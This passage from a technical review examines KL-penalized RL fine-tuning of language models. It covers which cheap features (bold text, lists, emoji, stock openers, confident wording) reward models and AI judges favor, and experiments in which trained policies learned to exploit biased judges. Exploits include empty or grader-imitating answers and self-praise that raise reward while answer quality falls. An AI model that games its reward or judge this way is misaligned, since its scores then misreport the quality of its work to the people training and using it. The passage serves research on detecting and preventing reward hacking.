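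They also measured the KL between the chat and base models at each token and found it much higher over the first few tokens than later. But they measured this on harmful answers that another model had written, which the chat model would almost never produce. The figures therefore show where the two models' predictions differ on those answers, not how the chat model's own KL divides across tokens under the chain rule.

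### A DPO model and its actual reference

Comparisons between base and chat models combine the effects of everything that happened after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, measured something closer to the KL that a penalty controls. They compared a policy, a Llama 3 model trained with repeated rounds of DPO, with its reference, the supervised checkpoint it started from. They estimated the KL at each position by sampling 1,000 tokens from the policy, and found that it was high over the early tokens and much lower later.

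They then sampled the first t tokens of each response from the DPO policy and the rest from the reference model. By the chain rule, every position after t adds no KL. For comparison, they blended the two models' predictions at every position, with a coefficient that set how strongly the DPO policy influenced the result. Switching models partway gave a better trade-off between reward and KL than blending. So did using the DPO policy only at tokens where the two models differed by more than a threshold.

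The result is consistent with the idea of high-leverage tokens, since the reference model preserved much of the benefit when continuing from a beginning it hadn't written. But because a reward model did the scoring, the experiment doesn't show whether those beginnings led to better answers or merely raised the reward model's scores.

The researchers also tested how much of a response a reward model needs to see during training. A model trained on whole responses picked the preferred answer in RewardBench, a test set for reward models, 75.85% of the time. One trained on only the first half of each response scored 75.88%, and one trained on the first quarter scored 69.92%. Although halving the responses barely changed the overall score, it lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 81% to 73% and raised it on reasoning from 70% to 78%. The overall result was similar when people had written the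 training responses, so the pattern doesn't depend on using responses from language models.

These scores show that a reward model can learn most of its preferences without seeing how responses end. They don't show that the first few words determine its preferences, because half a response is much longer than an opener.

### Why early tokens may change most

One explanation is that less likely tokens get larger gradients. A language model gives each possible next token a score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. When training raises the log probability of a token, the gradient with respect to that token's own logit is 1 − p, where p is its current probability. The gradient is 0.95 for a token at 5% and 0.02 for a token at 98%. If the base model already gives high probability to the rest of a refusal once it has begun, the opening words receive most of the training signal.

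Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) develop this argument for supervised fine-tuning and DPO in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They assume that after some position the base model gives each next token of the training response a probability above 1 − ε. At the start of training, the gradient of the model's predictions beyond that position is then smaller than C√(2ε), where C bounds how strongly the logits respond to its weights. As ε approaches zero, these later tokens contribute almost nothing to the update.

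Real text is less predictable than this assumption requires. The researchers measured Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but to around 0.5 rather than close to 1. They call this a soft version of their assumption. This result supports a bias toward early tokens, but later tokens can change as well, because a token with a probability of 0.5 still gets a gradient of 0.5.

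Reinforcement learning may add a second reason, because the judge scores only what the policy writes. Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that once a policy almost always refuses in its first few words, it rarely produces a harmful passage later on, so training has little chance to correct one. Something similar could happen with a stock opener. When all 16 replies in a GRPO group begin with "Okay", a fixed bonus for the word cancels out when the trainer subtracts the group's average. The bonus then stops reinforcing the opener, but the group also contains no replies without "Okay" from which the policy could learn an alternative.

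### Training that changes more than the beginning

Depending on what the judge rewards, the change can also spread across a response. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to improve the safety of reasoning models, which write out their working before giving a final answer. The reward covered both parts, with separate grades for assessing the request's safety in the working, avoiding harmful content, keeping the working and the answer consistent, and giving useful advice. The KL coefficient was 0.001, or 0.01 for the largest model (671 billion parameters).

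The trained model's KL divergence from the base model stayed high across token positions on safety prompts and low on general prompts. So both KL-penalized training and safety training can have effects beyond the first few tokens.

GRPO training with a simpler reward, a single verdict on whether each response was safe, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's share of safe final answers from 71.8% to 98.8%. Its score for sound safety reasoning on the same benchmark rose only from 24.6% to 27.3%. The more detailed method reached 98.9% for safe answers and 77.9% for reasoning. That method also included supervised examples, selected training data and an adjustment to protect general reasoning, so the reward may not explain the whole gain.

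High KL throughout a response doesn't prove better reasoning, however. A model could produce the same pattern by filling its working with formulaic safety statements, especially if the grader rewarded them.

Training with a program as the judge gives clearer evidence of substantive change. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) turned programming-contest problems into word problems and rewarded a model only when its final answer matched the output of a correct program. They trained with GRPO, also with a KL coefficient of 0.001. Qwen3-4B's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 28.3%. The larger Qwen3-8B solved 40% of a set of small mazes, up from 22% before training, although its training included no mazes.

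When the judge rewards only correct answers, a stock opener earns nothing unless it leads to more of them. The accuracy gains show that a weak KL penalty can accompany real improvement as well as a cosmetic habit, but we can't tell from them how much KL the runs used or at which tokens.

### Style and substance at the same price

An opener can also improve an answer, which makes it hard to separate superficial changes from substantive ones. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate them in Llama-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained an adjustment to the base model's final layer, which converts its internal state into token scores, to imitate the chat model's predictions. They kept the other layers fixed, so the adjustment could change only how the model selected tokens, not how it processed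 the text.

This limited change recovered an average of 58% of the chat model's gain on grade-school math and 78% of its gain on questions that test truthfulness. The base and chat models differed most over roughly the first 10 tokens, and the change brought the KL there close to zero. It was less successful at later positions, where the researchers believe the remaining differences reflect reasoning and use of context.

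One of the paper's examples shows both kinds of change. The problem is to find the total cost of several dozen pastries at different prices per dozen. The base model ignored the quantities, added the three prices and answered $203. The chat model began "To find the total cost", worked out subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, and correctly answered $694. The adjusted model used the same opening and found the same subtotals, but added them incorrectly and answered $894.

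The opening words helped the adjusted model find a better method, but its answer still had one wrong digit. The chain rule counts KL the same way for both kinds of token. If the reference model gave the right digit a probability of 5%, always writing it would add 3.00 nats, as much as always using an opener that began 5% of the reference model's replies. A small amount of KL at a few tokens could therefore reflect a new verbal habit, a better method or a corrected sum.

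The token studies don't show how much of this KL comes from a judge's errors. Most compare a base model with a finished assistant, and even the DPO study changes all the preferences at once. To isolate a bias, an experimenter would have to give the judge a known preference for one feature, leave the rest of its scoring unchanged, and compare the resulting policies.

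## Which inexpensive features judges favor

An experimenter can measure a judge's bonus for a feature, Δ, without training a policy. In a paired-edit test, the judge scores the same response with and without the feature, and the average difference in score estimates Δ. Ordinary preference data can't isolate the feature's effect because they don't record why a response won.

Removing a list from a response can leave choppy prose, and the judge may then lower the score because of the prose rather than the missing list. A language model can smooth the prose, but it may change other things as well. To deal with this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite a response to strengthen the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared these two versions with each other rather than with the original, so that side effects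 of rewriting would tend to appear in both.

### From a win rate to a bonus

Many studies report only how often the judge prefers the version with the feature. Under the Bradley-Terry formula this win rate is w = σ(Δ), so

Δ = ln( w/(1 − w) )

A win rate of 75% means a bonus of 1.1 points, and 90% means 2.2 points.

The conversion suits a judge whose verdicts vary at random. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so if it always scored a response 0.01 points higher with an emoji, the version with the emoji would win every pair and the formula would give an infinite bonus. A reward model's win rate reflects the size of the average bonus relative to its variation from pair to pair. When the scores are available, averaging their differences is a better way to estimate the bonus. The formula gives the bonus in Bradley-Terry points, so a trainer who rescales rewards would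 have to convert it before comparing it with β.

### Seven older judges

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, ran the test on seven judges. They collected open models' responses to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. For each feature, they selected responses that had it and removed it to make 200 pairs, each with one version that has the feature and one that doesn't. "Affirmative tone" covers openings such as "Sure, here are", which are similar to the "Okay" in the counseling run. The table gives the win rate in percent for the version with the feature, counting each tie as half a win.

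| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |
| Pairwise Llama 3 model | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 | 47.75 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |
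| Zephyr | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 | 21 |

The researchers prompted GPT-4 Turbo, a general model, to compare responses. The other six are open models that score or compare responses. Zephyr is a DPO model, so the researchers used its log probability ratio to its base model as the reward.

Six of the seven judges favored bold text, but they agreed on little else. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate for emoji was 86.75%, a bonus of about 1.9 points, while FsfairX's was 15%, a deduction of about 1.7. Optimization would add emoji under GPT-4 Turbo and remove them under FsfairX, though few people would notice the removal because fewer than 1% of the Arena responses in the researchers' data contained emoji.

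These estimates depend on how ties are counted. GPT-4 Turbo chose the emoji version in 73.5% of pairs, rated the other 26.5% as ties, and never chose the plain version. Excluding ties would raise its win rate to 100%, and the formula would again give an infinite bonus. The list column is also less certain than the others, because a detailed breakdown in the same paper implies 71% for GPT-4 Turbo and 82% for Zephyr, while the main results give 75.75% and 50%.

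Correcting a judge for some biases can leave others in place or make them worse. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several known biases, but not formatting bias. Bold text had a lower win rate with OffsetBias than with FsfairX, but the win rate for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

A judge's preference for formatting can also outweigh a difference in content. In two examples from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 ranked a plain response below a rival, but above it once the plain response was given extra formatting. One of the examples was a question about the length of a building's shadow. Both responses had the right answer, but the rival set out the mathematics more rigorously. These two examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens.

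### Judges from 2024 and 2025

Newer models have replaced most of these judges, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five later models on 50 answers, each written in both markdown and plain prose, and showed each pair in both orders. The style score is the share of verdicts favoring markdown minus the share favoring prose.

| Judge | Style score | Win rate, ties as half | Estimated bonus (points) |
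|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 88% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 86% | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 84% | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 70% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 55% | 0.2 |

Response order had little effect on the AI judges in this test, at most 0.04 on the same scale, although earlier researchers had worried that such judges favor whichever response comes first. The preference for markdown remained, and a preference for longer answers doesn't explain it. Claude Sonnet 4 strongly favored markdown even though it slightly preferred the shorter of two answers with the same content (a score of −0.12).

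Even GPT-4o's small bonus could matter under a weak KL penalty. If one Bradley-Terry point were one point of reward, a bonus of 0.2 at β = 0.05 would multiply a feature's odds by about 55, enough to take it from 5% of responses to 74%. A bonus of 0.2 corresponds to a win rate of 55%, which 100 verdicts can't reliably distinguish from 50% because the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. With 200 pairs, as in the older test, the margin is still about 7. A judge can therefore look neutral in a paired-edit test and still favor a feature enough that optimization would make it much more common.

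Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on formatting and other features, using 100 questions per feature. The models preferred the version with list-style structure 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. The AI judges chose a response that flattered the user in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

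### How few examples plant a bias

A reward model can learn a preference for lists from very few examples. Zhang and colleagues first removed every response with the features in question from their preference data. A reward model trained on the remaining data chose the list in 51% of paired edits. They then added pairs of responses that were identical except that one had a list, always labeling that one as the winner, and trained new reward models.

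| Share of added list pairs | Win rate for lists | Estimated bonus (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 0.04 |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 0.92 |
| 0.35% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 0.7% | 77.5% | 1.24 |
| 1.4% | 79.5% | 1.36 |

The original dataset had about 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is about 500 pairs at most, and 0.14% is about 100. In separate runs with bold text, the win rate rose from 57.5% to 61% at 0.14% and to 88% at 0.7%. The researchers later trained policies against several of these reward models.

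So few pairs may be enough because the two responses in each are identical except for a list, so only the list can explain the label. The responses in an ordinary pair differ in many ways, which makes its label weaker evidence about any one of them. The cleaned data also had no examples in which a response with a list lost, so nothing counteracted the added pairs. A developer whose data includes such examples would probably need more than 0.7% to get the same effect.

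*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) uses a similar mix, with 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs, and reports win rates of 89.0% and 92.5%. Zhang and colleagues list the same two win rates for one of their own reward models, so these may not be a separate measurement.

Real preference data can contain a similar imbalance that nobody planted. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which all four reward models they studied had trained on. When only one response was structured, it was labeled the better one 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. Yet on the edited pairs, the reward models disagreed with people about jargon more than half the time, mostly because the models favored it more. This is consistent with training turning a slight tendency in the labels into a strong bonus, but the experiment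 doesn't rule out other causes.

### Confident phrasing

Confidence is harder to isolate than formatting because adding "definitely" to a claim also changes its meaning. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, kept the wording of each response and appended a confidence score on a scale from 0 to 10. One copy of each response got a random score from 7 to 10, and the other got a score from 0 to 3. The responses came from RewardBench, which pairs a preferred response with a rejected one.

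The reward models favored the higher confidence rating, even on rejected responses. Most of the tests included an instruction that asked for a rating. Without it, the preference was weaker but didn't disappear. The paper shows these results only as charts, so we can't calculate the exact bonus.

The researchers also trained Llama 3 8B with PPO against an ordinary reward model, and asked for a confidence rating in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.19 to 0.27, while accuracy barely changed, from 71.0% to 71.9%. When training included no such requests, the gap was 0.18. For Mistral 7B, the gap rose less with the requests, from 0.19 to 0.21.

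*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) makes one of two candidate responses more assertive, which tests the effect of a confident tone more directly than putting a number at the end of an answer. With an ordinary judging prompt, this shifted the probability of the verdict by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the judge. If the two responses were otherwise evenly matched, that is a bonus of about 0.2 to 0.4 points. The bonus also depends on the judging prompt. The shift was 8 to 14 percentage points under a protocol in which judges assessed qualities such as fluency and authority, and 2 or less under the most resistant protocol.

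Judges may also give hedged answers lower scores. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B graded answers to job interview questions. One candidate, asked about handling feedback from teammates, said "I try to take it constructively and see it as a chance to grow". The model gave the answer a 1, citing a lack of detail. The paper attributes such scores to the tentative "I try to", but the answer is also short and general, so this example alone doesn't show that the hedge lowered its score.

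### When a preference is a bias

Readers may like headers and confident answers, in which case a judge that rewards them is correctly reflecting readers' preferences. People do seem to like lists. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, three people voted on each pair, and the majority chose the structured version about as often as the reward models did. Zhang and colleagues found lists in 38.8% of the winning responses in Chatbot Arena and 31.7% of the losing ones, although the winning responses were also longer.

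Soumik found less support for markdown. Two people compared 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With so few votes, the figure for people could easily be off by 12 points or more. The two experiments also tested different things. A list can help answer a question that asks for several items, but converting a whole answer to markdown may add little.

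Checking whether a judge still rewards a feature when the feature doesn't help is a better test of bias than an average win rate, which can't distinguish bias from a preference shared with readers. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the user asked for the category of a news headline. Both responses were "Arts & Culture", and GPT-4 preferred the one in bold. Bold can highlight a key phrase in a long answer, but here the phrase was the whole answer. Similarly, a high confidence rating is useful when the answer is correct but misleading when it is wrong, so a judge that rewards it in both cases is not measuring its usefulness.

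*BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test set from human votes, using only pairs in which people preferred the shorter response even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much markdown. A judge that rewards length or formatting regardless of content will do badly on these pairs. The test set can't be used to measure how often formatting helps, because it leaves out every case in which people preferred the longer response.

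Whether the bonus applies on every prompt also matters. Someone who wants headers in a long guide may not want them in a condolence note. A judge with the same preference would add points for headers in the guide and deduct points for them in the note, and a policy trained on its scores could learn when to use them. If the judge instead gives headers the same bonus on every prompt, the best policy multiplies the odds of a header by exp(Δ/β) even in the condolence note.

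Reward models can match people's average preference for structure without matching their choices on individual pairs. If the reward models and the human majority each chose structure 89.5% of the time, and their choices were unrelated, they would disagree on about 19% of pairs. The actual disagreement was about 15%. The reward models favored structure about as much as people did, but this slightly lower disagreement is weak evidence that they could tell which answers needed it.

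Some features, such as concreteness, are hard to classify without looking at how a response uses them. *BiasReducer* uses a benchmark that lists concreteness among seven superficial qualities, along with length and assertiveness, while Bharadwaj and colleagues treat a preference for vague answers as the flaw. Both can be right, because a specific figure may answer the question or may only make the response look well researched.

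### Base rates, bonuses and costs

The table below lists each feature's measured bonuses and the minimum KL needed to put it in 60% or 100% of responses. Except in the markdown and assertive wording rows, the bonuses are the lowest and highest among Zhang and colleagues' seven judges, converted from win rates. A negative bonus means at least one judge penalized the feature.

The table's base rates for bold and lists come from the supervised Llama 3 8B model that the same researchers started training from. Its rates for emoji, exclamation marks, links and affirmative tone are averages over Chatbot Arena responses from many different models, so a particular reference model could be far from them. Bold, for example, appeared in 0.37% of the Llama model's responses but in 17% of the losing responses on AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by GPT-4. For a model that starts at 17%, using bold in every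 response would take only 1.8 nats of KL divergence.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that only 5% of answers from 2023 models expressed any certainty or doubt when the prompt didn't ask for it. This is a rough upper limit on the base rate of assertive wording. The estimate of the judge's bonus for such wording assumes an ordinary judging prompt and evenly matched responses.

| Feature | Base rate | Bonus (points) | KL for 60% of responses (nats) | KL for every response (nats) |
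|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 27% | 0.0 to 2.7 | 0.24 | 1.31 |
| Exclamation mark | 17% | −0.9 to 1.4 | 0.46 | 1.76 |
| Affirmative tone | 6.9% | −1.3 to 2.1 | 0.96 | 2.68 |
| Assertive wording | at most 5% | 0.2 to 0.4 | at least 1.14 | at least 3.00 |
| Link | 1.1% | −1.0 to 1.9 | 2.02 | 4.47 |
| Emoji | 0.7% | −1.7 to 3.6 | 2.33 | 5.00 |
| Bold | 0.37% | −0.5 to 4.9 | 2.69 | 5.60 |
| Markdown in general | unknown | 0.2 to 2.0 | unknown | unknown |
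| Markdown header alone | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| High confidence rating | unknown | positive, size unknown | unknown | unknown |

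## Training runs with planted biases

A policy can adopt a feature that the judge favors and that adds little KL divergence, but these two properties don't determine how soon the policy learns it. The policy may learn to use a stock opener or a header before it learns to give better answers, because the same change raises the score on every prompt. For example, starting with a header raises scores on questions about both tax law and tomatoes, while learning more tax law raises scores only on the tax questions.

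A toy model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there are N prompts and a single shared weight sets the log odds of a feature on all of them. The judge adds Δ points for the feature. Each prompt also has its own weight, which sets the log odds of a better answer worth g points. All of these rates start at q. The average reward then rises with the shared weight at the rate Δq(1 − q), but with each prompt's own weight at only gq(1 − q)/N, because a better answer to one prompt doesn't help with the others. Gradient ascent moves each weight in proportion to its slope, so the reward from that weight grows with the square of the slope. Summed over the N separate weights, the reward from the feature initially grows

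NΔ²/g²

times as fast as the reward from better answers. With 1,000 prompts, a feature worth 0.2 points and a better answer worth 1 point, the ratio is 40.

Real networks don't have a separate weight for each prompt, and some real improvements, such as checking a sum before answering, help on many prompts. Optimizers such as Adam also rescale each weight's gradient, which would favor rarely updated weights. So the argument implies only that changes shared across many prompts appear early in training, and these changes may be useful or cosmetic.

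### Bold text and lists

Zhang and colleagues trained policies against the reward models they had biased with planted pairs. In their main comparison, the reward model chose the bold version of a response 83% of the time and the version with a list 80% of the time. The policies started from a supervised Llama 3 8B model that rarely used bold.

For offline DPO, the researchers sampled five responses from the starting model for each of about 60,000 prompts, paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, and trained with a KL coefficient of 0.1. Iterative DPO split the same prompts into three rounds of 20,000. Each round sampled from the latest policy, which also became the new reference model. PPO sampled from the current policy throughout training, with an initial KL coefficient of 0.01.

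| Model | Responses with bold | Least KL for bold (nats) | Responses with lists | Least KL for lists (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 0 | 27.0% | 0 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 0.06 | 44.8% | 0.07 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 0.74 | 46.9% | 0.09 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 0.93 | 55.6% | 0.18 |

The KL columns show the result of the two-outcome formula for the rates before and after training. Iterative DPO made bold text about 70 times more common, a change that requires less than one nat of KL divergence.

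The KL penalty probably doesn't explain why offline DPO stayed at 4.2%. At a coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy uses bold in half its responses once the bonus reaches 0.56 points. The 83% win rate suggests a bonus of about 1.6 points, though this conversion is rough for a reward model.

A shortage of examples is a more likely explanation. If every prompt had the same 0.37% base rate, only about 1.8% of the groups of five responses, or about 1,100 of the 60,000 prompts, would contain any bold text. The policy can't learn from the reward model to prefer bold on prompts where no response has it. In iterative DPO, the first round had only about 370 prompts with a bold response, but it left the policy with roughly the same bias as the full offline run. At a rate of 4.2%, about 3,900 of the next 20,000 prompts would have a bold response, so each round of training produces more examples for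 the next round to reward.

PPO also had a smaller KL coefficient, and iterative DPO measured divergence from a reference that moved with the policy. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the additional bold text came from fresh samples alone.

It also doesn't show how much came from the planted pairs. The researchers list two models from earlier papers that had the same starting point but used reward models trained on more preference data, with no planted pairs. One, trained with iterative DPO, used bold in 41.5% of responses, more than any policy in the table. The other, trained with PPO, used it in 7.9%.

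A separate experiment gives better evidence that planting had an effect. The researchers used offline DPO with four different reward models to train Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already formatted heavily. Even the reward model whose preference data contained no bold or lists made both more common. Adding bold pairs to that reward model's training data increased the policy's shift toward bold.

Best-of-n sampling from the same Instruct model had a smaller effect. With a reward model biased toward both features, the share of selected responses with bold rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n increased, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. If the reward model had always ranked bold above plain text, two independent draws would have raised the share with bold to 67%. So even a strongly biased reward model mostly ranked these responses by other features.

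The policies that picked up the habits also scored better on some standard tests. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 10.2% for the starting model to 33.1% after iterative DPO. The benchmark's judge, GPT-4, favors bold text and lists, so style may account for part of the gain. Accuracy on grade-school math, where style doesn't affect the score, rose from 76.9% to 80.5% with iterative DPO but fell to 73.6% with PPO.

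### Counting the rewarded examples

If a policy learns a habit only when it produces examples that the judge rewards, counting those examples before training should help predict what it will learn. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this with a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = N · p · FPR

Here N is the number of responses per training step, and p is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow some pattern. FPR is the judge's false-positive rate, the share of problems on which it accepts that pattern as a correct answer. Exposure is the expected number of rewarded examples per step at the start of training.

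Their judges compared a math answer with a reference answer and marked it correct or incorrect. Such judges sometimes accept responses that contain no answer. The researchers studied 14 patterns of this kind, including stray punctuation, random characters, an opening phrase with nothing after it, unsupported claims of correctness, and text that imitates instructions to the grader.

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced the patterns on its own (19 of 174,760 sampled responses), so the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. They made three starting policies this way. Each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. A pattern could then be common under one policy and rare under another while the judge's false-positive rate for it stayed the same.

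The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs, including three control runs without planted patterns, and used seven judges. Each run lasted 300 steps of 256 responses, with the judge's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when its share of wrong but accepted answers on test problems had risen by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row.

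In all 12 runs where this happened, training first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate came first in only 6 of them, and the pattern the starting policy produced most often came first in only 2. In one follow-up run, the policy produced one pattern in 2.1% of responses and another in 0.6%. The judge accepted the first on 61% of problems and the second on 90%. Their exposures were 3.3 and 1.4, and training exploited the more common pattern first.

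False-positive rates alone still separated the patterns that training exploited at any point from the rest well, with a score of 0.937 compared with 0.974 for exposure, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. General accuracy predicted exploitation poorly. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was exploited from all three starting policies, while the one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited from only one.

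Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. The step at which it began was close to inversely proportional to exposure, and the winning pattern had typically been rewarded a few hundred times by then. Without planting, the combined exposure of all 14 patterns would have been below 0.03. Extrapolating the fitted curve to that level, well outside the data, gives more than 10,000 steps before exploitation.

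A feature's base rate therefore affects discovery time much more than KL. If a pattern is 100 times rarer, training needs about 100 times as many steps to find it, but using it in every response adds only another 4.6 nats of KL. For rare features, the wait for a first example can be a stronger protection than the KL penalty. Common features don't have this protection, since a policy that uses lists 27% of the time produces about 69 examples per step at 256 responses per step. However, lists usually earn a small bonus rather than full acceptance, so the number of rewards needed in these runs doesn't directly apply to them.

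### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

The runs used a hard set and an easy set of problems. The untrained policy had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts and each easy problem five to seven times. All of the exploitation happened on hard problems, and the way GRPO scores responses helps explain this.

After subtracting the group's average reward, GRPO divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses in a group, each accepted one gets an advantage of

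√( 7(1 − q) / (8q) )

The advantage sets how strongly the update reinforces a response. An accepted response has an advantage of 2.5 when the judge accepts one response in eight, and 0.35 when it accepts seven in eight. Early in training, vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of responses to hard problems and 64% of responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

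Rejected responses also matter, because a pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts responses containing it more often than the others in their group. A pattern accepted 61% of the time does far better than average on hard problems and slightly worse on easy ones. Patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not gain on easy problems, while an exposure of 1.9 was enough for a pattern to gain on hard ones. The two sets of problems also came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

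Dividing by the standard deviation could also amplify the effect of a small style bonus. Suppose eight responses have equal scores except that one gets a bonus for a header. Its advantage is 2.5 whether the bonus is 0.01 points or 1 point, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the bonus. When the responses also differ in quality, those differences increase the standard deviation and reduce the bonus's effect. A weak bias would therefore have the most influence on prompts where the responses would otherwise get nearly equal scores.

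The same comparison within groups explains why the first exploit was sometimes replaced. At the start, a pattern only has to beat ordinary attempts. Once it fills most of each group, the group's average acceptance rate approaches the pattern's own, and only something the judge accepts more often can bring a further gain. In six runs, including the follow-ups, another pattern took over later, and each time it had a higher false-positive rate than the first. In one other run, the first pattern remained because the policy had already stopped producing the one the judge accepted more often. A pattern's early success thus depends on how often the policy samples it, but the judge's acceptance rate matters more later, provided the policy still samples the alternative.

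When Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block the pattern that had won earlier, training exploited a different pattern, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. They had recorded predictions for four runs of this kind, and the pattern predicted from exposure won in three.

Planting the patterns limits what we can conclude from these results. In the main runs, the patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and all the runs with exploitation started from only three policies. Six follow-up runs planted only two patterns each, in 3% to 3.8% of examples, and exposure correctly predicted the winner in all six. But these runs also used a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and no KL penalty. A penalty would offset some of the reward for a pattern as it became more frequent, and the experiment didn't test whether this would change the order in which the policy discovers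 patterns.

### A bonus added to a clean score

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the bias in the judge instead of the policy. Their environment, CHERRL, uses two AI judges. One grades a response against a rubric. The other checks for a chosen feature, and the reward is

reward = rubric score + α · b

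where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. Because the environment records the rubric score separately, researchers can see whether a rising reward comes from better answers or from the bonus. The rubric judge may have biases of its own, so its score is a reference point rather than true quality.

The features were particular words, polite or reassuring phrases, praise for the response itself, and a rigid three-part structure. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks and health questions, planting one feature per run with α = 0.5. They describe the objective as KL-regularized. The bonus was large, because they counted a response as successful once its rubric score exceeded 0.5.

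Training exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations. The researchers dated the start of exploitation to when two signs appeared together: a gap between the reward and the rubric score, and a rise in the feature among high-scoring responses. They also used an odds ratio to measure how the feature related to success in the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio of 1 means responses with the feature succeeded as often as those without it, and a lower ratio means they succeeded less often.

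| Task | Feature | Odds ratio with success | Step when exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Polite or reassuring phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Three-part structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Training took longer to find features that went with worse answers. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a feature's net advantage is its bonus minus what the judge deducts for the rest of the response. A reassuring closing can follow an answer without making it worse, so training can reinforce it along with good answers from the start.

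There were only six runs, and the researchers did not try to equalize the features' base rates, so exposure might explain part of the same order. They suggest that rarity explains the two combinations in which training never exploited the bonus, reassuring phrases on instruction tasks and the three-part structure on health questions.

Once exploitation had begun, most features spread quickly, but the three-part structure took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses. Varying α from 0.3 to 1.0 barely changed that speed. The structure was also harder for the model to write. When the researchers asked for each feature in the prompt, the model produced the structure 66% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features. A feature that takes only a few words therefore spreads more easily than one that requires planning the whole response, even at the same bonus.

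Models that learned these habits also gave worse answers. On a separate instruction-following test, the model trained without a planted bias scored 33.3%, while those trained with the word and structure biases scored 27.3% and the one trained with the self-praise bias scored 23.7%. On health questions, the unbiased run scored 47.4 and the self-praise run 36.1, below the untrained model's 42.8. Scores on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark with an AI judge, often held up, and Wang and colleagues suspect that its judge favors some of the same habits.

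Some of these problems would remain even if the judge read the rubric without bias. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that strong judges prefer the trained model when they use the rubric but the original model when they judge without it. The trained model improved mostly on criteria that reward the presence of something, such as completeness, which a policy can often meet by adding text.

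### Exploits that were ordinary mistakes

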